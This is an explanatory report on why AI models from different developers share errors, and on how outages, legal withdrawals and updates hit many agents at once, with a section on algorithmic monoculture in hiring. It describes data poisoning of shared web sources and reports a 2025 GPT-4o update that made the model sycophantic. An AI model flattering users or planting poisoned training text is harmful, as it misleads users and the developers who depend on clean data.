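Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies. Developers filter these pages and add sources such as Wikipedia, books and public code. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60% of the training mix and Wikipedia 3%. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama models reports 67% from Common Crawl, another 15% from a cleaned-up version of the same archive, and 4.5% each from Wikipedia and the code site GitHub. The two competitors therefore took most of their text from one archive, though they filtered it differently and collected it years apart.

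Developers now disclose less about their training data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report published with the model, lists only broad kinds of data, such as public web pages, material from other companies, contractors' work and text written by AI. Outsiders cannot calculate from such lists how much training data leading models share. Licensing deals may increase the overlap, since the discussion site Reddit sells access to its posts to both Google and OpenAI.

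A model learns to predict its training text, including the mistakes in it. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine models wrote in C. At least 62% had a security flaw, and the models made broadly the same errors, which Ghanem attributes to insecure code in the training data. But the comparison can't rule out that the models share errors because C makes some mistakes easy for any programmer.

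Models can also share gaps in their knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Facts that appear rarely and follow no pattern, such as a little-known person's birthday, are hard to learn from text. Two models trained on the same text should therefore be unreliable about the same people, but they won't necessarily give the same wrong birthday.

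If such gaps are common, a model should get questions that need the same missing knowledge right or wrong together. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for such groups of questions in the answers of 24 models. Apart from overall ability, the largest pattern was a preference for some answer letters over others, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted an answer as right only if the model chose it in every order of the options, a marginal pattern remained, which Ali linked to two pairs of near-duplicate models and the same small model. This method can't detect a gap that all 24 models share, because a question that every model gets wrong doesn't distinguish between the models.

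Models may also make similar errors because the text they learn from contains human biases. Spiro compared the average errors of the three forecasting models with those of people on Metaculus in five subject areas. For questions settled before November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models inherited people's biases. But five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, and a run of surprising events in one area would push the errors of people and models in the same direction.

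Overlapping training data also creates a security risk. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material where developers will collect it, and Ghanem cites research that found it practical at modest cost even for very large web datasets. If several developers use the same source, one planted claim can reach all their models. A reviewing agent from one developer may then accept a flaw that another developer's writing agent learned to produce from the poisoned text. But the claim may miss some models, because developers collect pages on different dates and filter them differently. Ghanem suggests planting harmless markers in public sources to find out which models learn from them.

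### Models trained on other models' outputs

Some developers distil models openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. A system that combines a Qwen-based version with a Llama-based one uses base models from different companies, but DeepSeek trained both on the same examples.

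Other cases are disputed. In the same month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had violated OpenAI's terms by using its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accusations come from competitors and, even if accurate, do not show how much the outputs changed the resulting models.

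Distillation can also happen by accident, because developers collect web pages that contain AI-written text. DeepSeek acknowledged in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that its web data included many answers from OpenAI's models, so its model may have learned from them indirectly.

A model distilled from another should share its teacher's rare mistakes as well as its common ones. The near-identical mistakes of the Google and Writer models fit this pattern, though their cause is unknown. Goel and colleagues tried to exclude the effects of distillation by comparing only models from different developers. This avoids comparing a company's model with one distilled from it by the same company, but it doesn't exclude models that learned from a competitor's. Hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base, so distillation between developers probably transfers mostly what is explicit in the teacher's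 text.

### Similar post-training

Rewards in post-training often depend on how people or other models rate the model's answers. Different developers can hire the same firm, such as Scale AI, to supply these ratings. They also use similar reward methods and public sets of example answers, and compete on the same benchmarks.

A benchmark can encourage the same habit in different developers' models, even if no developer trains on its questions. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better than one that answers "I don't know". A similar habit could lead the shop's three agents to assume a starting date for the 30 days instead of asking for one, even if each ran on a different developer's model.

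Goel and colleagues found evidence of convergence during post-training. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar models from different developers were within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The researchers suggest that these models learned from similar sets of instructions.

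They also measured a few models before and after instruction tuning. The scores below use CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. Falcon is a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Mamba is an alternative to the usual transformer architecture.

| Pair of models | CAPA before tuning | CAPA after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
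| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |

All five pairs became more alike after tuning. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because each tuned model has the same pre-training as its untuned version.

Greater confidence could explain part of the rise, though. Suppose two models prefer the same option on every two-option question, and that option is right half the time. If each gives its preferred option a probability of 60%, CAPA is 0.04. If tuning raises the probability to 90%, CAPA rises to 0.64, even though both models still prefer the same options as before. Goel and colleagues found that their overall trend held under a version of CAPA that leaves out confidence, but they did not separate tuned from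 untuned models in that check.

Some of the resemblance that post-training produces may be easy to reverse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers to open-ended requests more varied. The models could therefore produce other answers, and their similarity was partly due to their default behavior.

### Similar architecture

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compare each token with the earlier ones when predicting the next. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text. If the transformer design caused the shared errors, a Mamba model should make different errors.

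Goel and colleagues conclude that using a different architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models they compared were the most similar pair despite having different architectures, which suggests that a shared developer and its data matter more.

The same figures are also consistent with an effect of architecture. The Falcon Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, both before and after tuning. But the researchers compared existing models, so the two Falcon models may differ in training data as well as architecture. The comparison also included only one Mamba model, which is too few to generalise from.

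To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train different designs on the same text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) did this with 18 small models, in six sets of one transformer, one Mamba model and one RWKV model. The models in each set received the same text in the same order, split into tokens in the same way. The three designs went through similar stages as they learned. Across all the models in the study, simple properties of a word, such as how common it is and which words usually precede it, explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

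This suggests that training text influences a model's predictions more than its architecture does, at least early in training. But the 18 models each had fewer than 170 million parameters, and the study measured predictions of the next word, not wrong answers to questions. *From Architecture to Output* (2026), which examines why language models make false statements, finds no evidence that architecture matters more than data.

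### Convergence with capability

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even when some are trained on text and others on images, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, text and images are both partial records of the same world, and a good enough model of either will represent that world in the same way.

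The hypothesis concerns representations, the numbers by which a model encodes an input. The researchers compared a vision model with language models in four steps:

1. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions.
2. The vision model turned each image into an embedding, and the language model did the same for each caption.
3. For each item, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model.
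4. They counted how many of the ten were the same items in both lists, and averaged this share over the whole set.

Unrelated models would score about 1% (10/1,023). Better language models matched the vision model more closely, although they had learned mainly from text.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement is only coarse. One pair of models scored 13.5% for agreement on the original images but 0.8% when the neighbours came from a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The most recent language models also matched the vision model less well than the original trend predicted from their reasoning benchmark scores.

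Size can also make models look alike, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Several common similarity measures give unrelated models a score above zero. That score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of values in each embedding and n is the number of items compared. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs, and researchers often report only the highest-scoring one.

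To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. After this correction, the trend towards a common overall arrangement largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is still a coarse test, so the remaining agreement may only reflect broad categories.

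Scaling up may not close the gap between text and image representations. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, and traces the mismatch to the data itself.

These objections mostly concern comparisons between text and images, but the shop's agents all run on language models, which do resemble each other internally. Koepke and colleagues compared the similarities that six language models from several families assigned to captions within a category, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

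Text embeddings from one model can even be translated into those of another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator without showing it both models' embeddings of the same text. In one test with about 8,000 texts, the translated embedding was closest to the other model's embedding of the right text in 99% of cases. Using the original embeddings without translation did no better than chance.

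Language models are trained on much of the same text, so close agreement between them does not show that they have converged on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that when two possible sources of a pattern always occur together, measuring correlations can't establish which of them a model represents. To tell whether agreement comes from the world or from shared text, researchers would need models trained on text with little overlap.

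Convergence on reality would also lead good models to agree on right answers, but it does not by itself explain why they make the same mistakes. The most likely causes of shared mistakes are misleading text and similar post-training, and developers of the best models may have more of both in common. Internal similarity is also an unreliable guide to behaviour, since Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved alike although their representations did not match.

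### A test case: what four models believe about writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) tried to trace shared errors to a common source. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left and whether people use it for religion. The models' answers matched a database that Fukui had built earlier on 74.5% to 81.5% of the questions.

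All four models were wrong on the same 172 questions. If their errors were independent, this would have happened about five times. In 137 cases, the models answered yes where the database recorded no, and 75 of these concerned religion. Fukui argues that most text about lesser-known scripts comes from outsiders, such as missionaries and ethnographers, who emphasised sacred uses. The models would then have learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with religion. Because four companies built the models separately, Fukui concludes that the bias comes from the text the models have in common.

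Some of the 172 are probably mistakes in the database. It records that Arabic script and Japanese hiragana do not use diacritics, although both add small marks to their characters. It also records that hieratic and demotic, two ancient Egyptian scripts, did not run from right to left, although scribes normally wrote them that way. A language model helped build the database, and Fukui acknowledges that some of the answers about religion are debatable. For example, Buddhists used the Mongolian and Manchu scripts to copy sacred texts.

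Without the religion questions, the models wrongly said yes in 62 of the 97 joint errors. Fukui tests this against an even split and concludes that the models tend to attribute to scripts features they lack. But an even split is the right comparison only if half the correct answers are no. If about two thirds are no, unbiased errors would produce a split similar to the one Fukui found.

Fukui's main statistic is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Fukui calculated how often each model wrongly said yes or no to each of ten questions, then subtracted the rate expected from guessing. The resulting figures had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between models. The expected rate comes from the database, so it varies between questions but is the same for all four models, and subtracting it makes even unrelated error rates correlate. If the models' error rates were unrelated to each other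 and to the expected rate, and the expected rate had four times the variance of each model's, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of 0.8. Fukui reports that the error rates matched less closely without the subtraction. The models' accuracy on individual scripts, which does not involve the subtraction, had correlations of 0.37 to 0.58.

The models probably do share some misconceptions about these scripts, but the study doesn't show where they come from. Fukui did not examine or vary the training text, and similar post-training could also make models answer yes too often. A researcher could search the public training data of an open model such as OLMo for claims about religious use, then train one copy with those claims and another without. If only the first copy labeled the scripts religious, those claims would be the cause.

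### How far experiments have separated the causes

Spiro lists overlapping text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons for the forecasting models' correlated errors, but says the study cannot separate them. Most comparisons between finished models cannot separate them either. The experiment with 18 small models isolated the effect of architecture, and Tang and colleagues' work on subliminal learning isolated the effects of starting weights and data order, but neither measured whether models give the same wrong answers.

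The most direct evidence is for post-training, because Goel and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after it. Overlapping training text is at least as plausible a cause, but it is harder to test without control over the training data. Researchers with that control could divide a large collection of text into two parts with no documents in common. They could then train two models on one part and a third on the other, using the same architecture and post-training procedure for all three, and count the joint errors of each pair. Adding a second architecture and a second post-training procedure would require eight combinations of text, architecture and procedure, with at least two models for each. Academic groups could afford this with small models, but only a few companies could repeat it at the scale of the models behind most agents.

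## Outages, withdrawals and updates that affect many agents at once

When models from different developers stop working at the same time, the cause is usually a common supplier, a legal order or a sudden shift in demand. Similarity between models often leads them to give the same wrong answers, but it does not cause simultaneous outages. An update can also change how every agent on a model behaves while leaving them all running.

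### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within an hour and a half of each other. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

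| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including its API and coding agent | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok, including its API | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at the Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

By these records, all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, as Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI said it fixed the routing error at 15:17, which would cut the overlap to 34 minutes, but its status page recorded more errors afterwards. Claude and ChatGPT failed only for some users and requests.

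Users also complained about Google's Gemini. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that outside monitoring showed the Gemini API failing more often between about 14:45 and 15:15, but that Google did not report an incident.

Some customers who paid for two providers had problems with both at once. *AI* (2026), an incident record from Duke University's IT office, lists problems on the same morning with Claude and with services that use OpenAI's models.

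### Whether the outages had a common cause

No one has confirmed a common cause for the three outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failure that day, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

A link between the Grok and Claude outages is plausible, because SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, and Anthropic rents computing power at the Memphis site. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure had failed. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis, although Elon Musk promised corrective action. Claude recovered about 50 minutes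 before Grok, possibly because Anthropic moved work to its other clouds or because Claude had a separate fault.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the fault was its own. The company had a similar problem on 14 July with routing, the step that sends each user's request to a computer with room to handle it. A change to OpenAI's settings sent too much web traffic to too few machines and disrupted ChatGPT for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

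Coincidence is easier to believe for some of these overlaps than for others. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, the companies' published figures put ChatGPT's availability over 90 days at 99.64% and that of Claude's website at 99.4%. That is about 7.8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two fail independently, the time they should spend down together in 90 days is:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes

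ChatGPT and Claude were down at the same time for 93 minutes on 3 September. But the 2.8 minutes expected by chance is an average over many 90-day periods, most of which would have no overlap. Suppose ChatGPT's downtime came in four equal outages and Claude's in five. Each pair of outages would overlap by chance with probability (1.95 + 2.6) / 2,160 hours, or about 0.2%. With 20 pairs, the chance of at least one overlap in 90 days is about 4%, so an overlap should happen about once every six years. Outages probably also cluster in American working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, which would make overlaps more common.

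Claude's trouble and Grok's began seven minutes apart, which is harder to attribute to chance. If each service has five outages in 90 days, the probability that one of Claude's begins within seven minutes of one of Grok's by coincidence is about 0.3%. The number of Grok outages is a guess, and people notice striking coincidences after the fact, so the timing supports a link through Memphis but doesn't prove one.

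### How users can spread an outage

If enough users switch, an outage at one provider can cause an outage at another, even if the two share no suppliers. ITPro mentions speculation on X that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, which is consistent with this, but OpenAI blamed routing and has not said that extra traffic contributed. Gemini's reported failures coincided almost exactly with OpenAI's routing error. Users and software switching from ChatGPT to Gemini could explain this, but there is no traffic data to confirm it.

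When an AI service fails, users who switch to its competitors can overload them. Suppose three equally large services each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each must handle 105% of its capacity. A small service is at greater risk when a large one fails. If a tenth of the large service's users move to a competitor one fifth its size, the competitor's traffic rises by half.

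Software can add to the load by repeating failed requests. If half of all attempts fail and a program tries up to four times, each request produces an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 attempts, or nearly two. The extra attempts make an overloaded service fail more often, which leads to more attempts. Tauschek therefore recommends limiting retries and using "circuit breakers", which stop a program from calling a failing service for a while.

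### Failures at Amazon, Cloudflare and Google in 2025

Engineers could trace the causes of earlier outages. On 20 October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other and left a database service in Northern Virginia without a working internet address. Other Amazon services needed that database, so the fault also disrupted server launches, traffic distribution and login checks. Tauschek says the whole incident lasted more than 14 hours, partly because backlogs remained after the database came back. The disruption to any one product may have been much shorter. Tauschek lists ChatGPT among the disrupted services, and the search company Perplexity also blamed AWS for the loss of its AI service that day.

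OpenAI did not announce its large computing contract with Amazon until the following month, so ChatGPT's trouble probably came through some supporting service rather than the computers that ran the model. A buyer who asked only where OpenAI ran its models could have missed this dependency.

On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare outage prevented many people from opening ChatGPT or Claude, although the fault was not in the models. Cloudflare's network handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, and part of its function is to distinguish people from automated programs. A database change doubled the size of a file used for this, and Cloudflare sent the larger file to all its data centres around the world, where its traffic software failed on receiving it. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took nearly six.

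One supplier can also depend on another. In June 2025, Google copied a faulty policy update to its cloud regions within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare stored some of its data with Google, so several Cloudflare services failed for nearly two and a half hours, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. A company that used Workers AI as a backup for Google's cloud would have lost both.

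OpenAI's incidents in July 2026 show that such faults can reach one developer's products by different routes. On 19 July, according to OpenAI (2026), cloud maintenance in one region disrupted ChatGPT and some Codex requests for about an hour. Two days later, maintenance by an infrastructure provider affected a login database, and some people could not sign in. OpenAI (2026) reports that those already signed in could continue and that the API's model responses were not directly affected. An agent could therefore have kept working while the employee responsible for it was locked out.

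On 23 July a provider's network maintenance disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex together. The provider's automatic defence against malicious traffic floods then activated in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic, causing a second wave of errors. OpenAI said it would spread critical services over more regions. Doing so would help with a regional fault, but not with one that a supplier copies everywhere, as Cloudflare did.

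### Models withdrawn by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A product that could run only on one of these models would have lost access to it for 19 days, about 35 times the 13 hours that Claude's website was down in 90 days.

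The shop in the earlier example would have needed a different model. Buying the same one through a second cloud would not have helped, because the order applied to the model itself. An older Claude model could have worked, since the order removed only the newest two, and switching to one would probably have required fewer changes than moving to another developer. But older models may fail at tasks that a product's designers assumed the model could do, and a second American developer is subject to the same export-control law.

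An agent's vendor may also have to re-test the agent's instructions, tools and safety filters on the replacement model. Most businesses can postpone work during a three-hour outage instead of switching models, but few can do so for 19 days, particularly if they don't know when the original model will return.

Suppliers can also end a service under the terms of a contract, usually with more warning. SpaceX disclosed in a filing that either side could end its May 2026 computing agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). Losing that capacity could make Claude slower or harder to access until Anthropic found a replacement, though it would not remove the model from the market.

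### Updates that change every agent's answers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

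OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked useful alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the effect of an older one that limited sycophancy. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

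ChatGPT never went down, so a system that switches to a backup only when it receives error messages would have kept using the altered model. If the shop's reviewing agent changed in this way, it might approve more of the writing agent's faulty code, and the shop would see only that reviews were going more smoothly. Every other company using the same version would have the problem at the same time.

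Customers who use a model through an API can often choose a dated version, which protects them from surprise changes until the developer retires it. They can also detect changes by repeating a fixed test. Suppose the shop gives its reviewing agent 100 programs with planted faults every day, and the agent normally misses about ten. Chance alone would move that number by about three either way (√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3). If the agent suddenly misses 25, the shop has good reason to suspect an update. The test can only detect changes in how well the agent finds the kinds of fault the shop planted.

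### What a backup provider adds

To see how much a shared cloud can matter, suppose a service is down whenever its own systems fail, which happens 0.4% of the time, or its cloud fails, which happens 0.1% of the time. If all these failures are independent, one service is down for about 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours.

With a backup on a separate cloud, both services must fail for work to stop:

P(both down) = (1 − 0.996 × 0.999)² ≈ 0.0025%

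That is 13 minutes a year. If the two services share a cloud, work also stops whenever the cloud fails:

P(both down) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.004² ≈ 0.10%

That is 8.9 hours a year, about 40 times as long. Adding a third service on the same cloud would cut that by only about eight minutes, because the cloud causes nearly all the downtime.

| Arrangement | Downtime a year, separate clouds | Downtime a year, shared cloud |
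|---|---|---|
| One service and a backup; switching always works | 13 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| One service and a backup; switching works 95% of the time | 2.4 hours | 10.6 hours |
| Three services, all needed, no backups | 131 hours | 113 hours |

If switching fails one time in 20, downtime with separate clouds is about 11 times longer. Ticong suggests testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without requesting new access or rebuilding their instructions. Tauschek recommends testing with real requests and tool calls, and reserving enough capacity to make the switch practical.

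The table's last row applies to the shop if its writing, reviewing and testing agents run on three different models and it needs all of them to release a feature. Using different models may catch more mistakes, but the process then stops about three times as often as it would on one model. Letting each model replace the others during an outage would prevent these stoppages, but two agents would then share a model and their errors would likely be more correlated. The shop could let the agents keep writing code during an outage but hold back releases until the usual reviewing model is available again.

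The value of a backup also depends on what has failed:

| Event | The same model through a second cloud | Another developer's model | A company's own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre or cloud outage | Helps if the second cloud has spare capacity | Helps unless it uses the same site or cloud | Helps if the copy runs elsewhere |
| Cloudflare outage | Helps if requests do not pass through Cloudflare | Helps on the same condition | Helps if the company's own network avoids Cloudflare |
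| Users moving between services | Helps if capacity is reserved | May fail under the extra load | Helps, since outsiders cannot use it |
| Legal withdrawal of a model | Does not help | Helps unless the order covers it too | Remains usable in practice, though an order could make its use illegal |
| Update that changes answers | Helps only if that cloud keeps the old version | Helps once someone notices the change | Does not change unless the company changes it |

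A backup for an agent must also take over unfinished work. Tauschek points out that a request to a long-running agent may fail after minutes of work, several tool calls and partly completed changes. If the shop's agent refunds a customer and loses access to its model before recording the refund, a backup that restarts the task may refund the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by saving the agent's progress outside the provider's systems and giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment software ignores a repeated request.

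## Similar models in hiring, lending and financial markets

Competing employers, banks and investment funds do not normally coordinate their decisions, but if they use similar models, they may all reject the same person or buy the same shares. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Most studies of its effects use mathematical models or simulations, though a few examine real job applications and investments.

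### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can each gain by adopting a shared algorithm and still end up worse off than if none of them had. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool:

1. Each candidate has a true value to an employer, which the firms can't see.
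2. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a vendor's algorithm. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would get the same one.
3. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak, and each firm cares only about hiring the strong one. A firm's own ranking puts the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The vendor's ranking puts the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%.

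If both firms use the vendor, they hire the top two candidates on its list, so one of them gets the strong candidate 80% of the time. If both make their own rankings, the firm that goes first hires the strong candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm chooses between the strong candidate and one weak one, and hires the strong one 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). So one of the two firms gets the strong candidate 50% + 50% × 65% = 82.5% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

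| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the vendor | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the strong candidate, compared with 41.25% when both use their own rankings. If the first firm passes over the strong candidate, a second firm with its own ranking may still hire them, whereas one using the shared ranking repeats the mistake.

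Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists however accurate the firms' own rankings are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either must be better on average than that ranking's runner-up. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others do not, including one in which sharing a ranking makes no difference.

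The loss was small in the worked cases. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire was worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, the total value of the hires fell by about 4%. A much better algorithm would avoid the loss altogether. If the vendor's ranking in the example put the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, two firms sharing it would hire that candidate 90% of the time.

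Later work puts a bound on the possible loss. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a proof that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half the best possible total value. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But a bound of this kind means little if a bad hire can cost more than it brings in. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases where firms lost overall when they could have gained.

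### Rejection by every employer

Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker rejects the same person. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Creel and Hellman treat it as the main danger of monoculture. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), they argue that an arbitrary hiring decision is not in itself a legal or moral problem. They worry instead about one algorithm's arbitrary judgement shutting a person out of job after job.

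*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how much different systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants should be rejected by all three. If 25% are, the measure is 2. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data made them more likely to fail the same people, but the effect of sharing a foundation model was less clear.

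Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems and found some people whom every available system misclassified. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail*, they also tested models on skin images and found a racial disparity in the models' combined failures that did not appear in dermatologists' predictions.

Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of leaderboard errors appeared earlier, simulated systemic exclusion with language models and real résumés. All the firms in a market had the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. The researchers compared five ways for firms to rank applicants:

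- every firm uses the same model
- each uses a randomly chosen model from the same company
- each uses one of the latest models from five companies
- each uses a model chosen at random from all 20 in the study
- each ranks applicants at random, without a model

When every firm uses the same model, they all interview the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% get no interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get none. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. Using models from one company, or only the latest models, excluded slightly more people, but far fewer than when every firm used the same model.

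Not all of this exclusion is a mistake. If every firm could judge applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would again get no interviews. A high exclusion rate can therefore come from shared errors or shared accuracy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about measuring agreement between models, finding that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear if the researcher chooses a different baseline for how much agreement to expect.

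In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt reached a more reassuring conclusion about exclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled each other, but all 50 rarely rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's decisions. This does not necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because a person is more likely to find a favourable model among 50 than among 20, and the tasks and cutoffs may also differ. A job applicant benefits from variety across models and prompts only if the employers they apply to use different ones.

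### Four million real applications

The most direct evidence about real decisions concerns an older kind of algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and compared their play with that of an employer's existing staff. Using its models, the company advised against an average of 42% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because recruiters were unlikely to look at them.

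Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also predicted that fewer applicants would be rejected for every position they applied for than actually were.

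Employers occasionally shared exactly the same model, but few people applied to two employers that did. Reused data probably mattered more than shared models. Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other application in that period, so one bad session could count against a person at many employers, even if each had its own model.

Some applicants may also have been weak candidates for every job they tried, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected if companies decided independently. But the résumés were designed to be about equally attractive, so there were few weak applicants for every company to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how often separate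 employers would reject the same real people.

Applying more widely would have reduced applicants' risk of being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the study, every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant who kept to positions similar to those they had chosen would have needed to apply for about 25 to get that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

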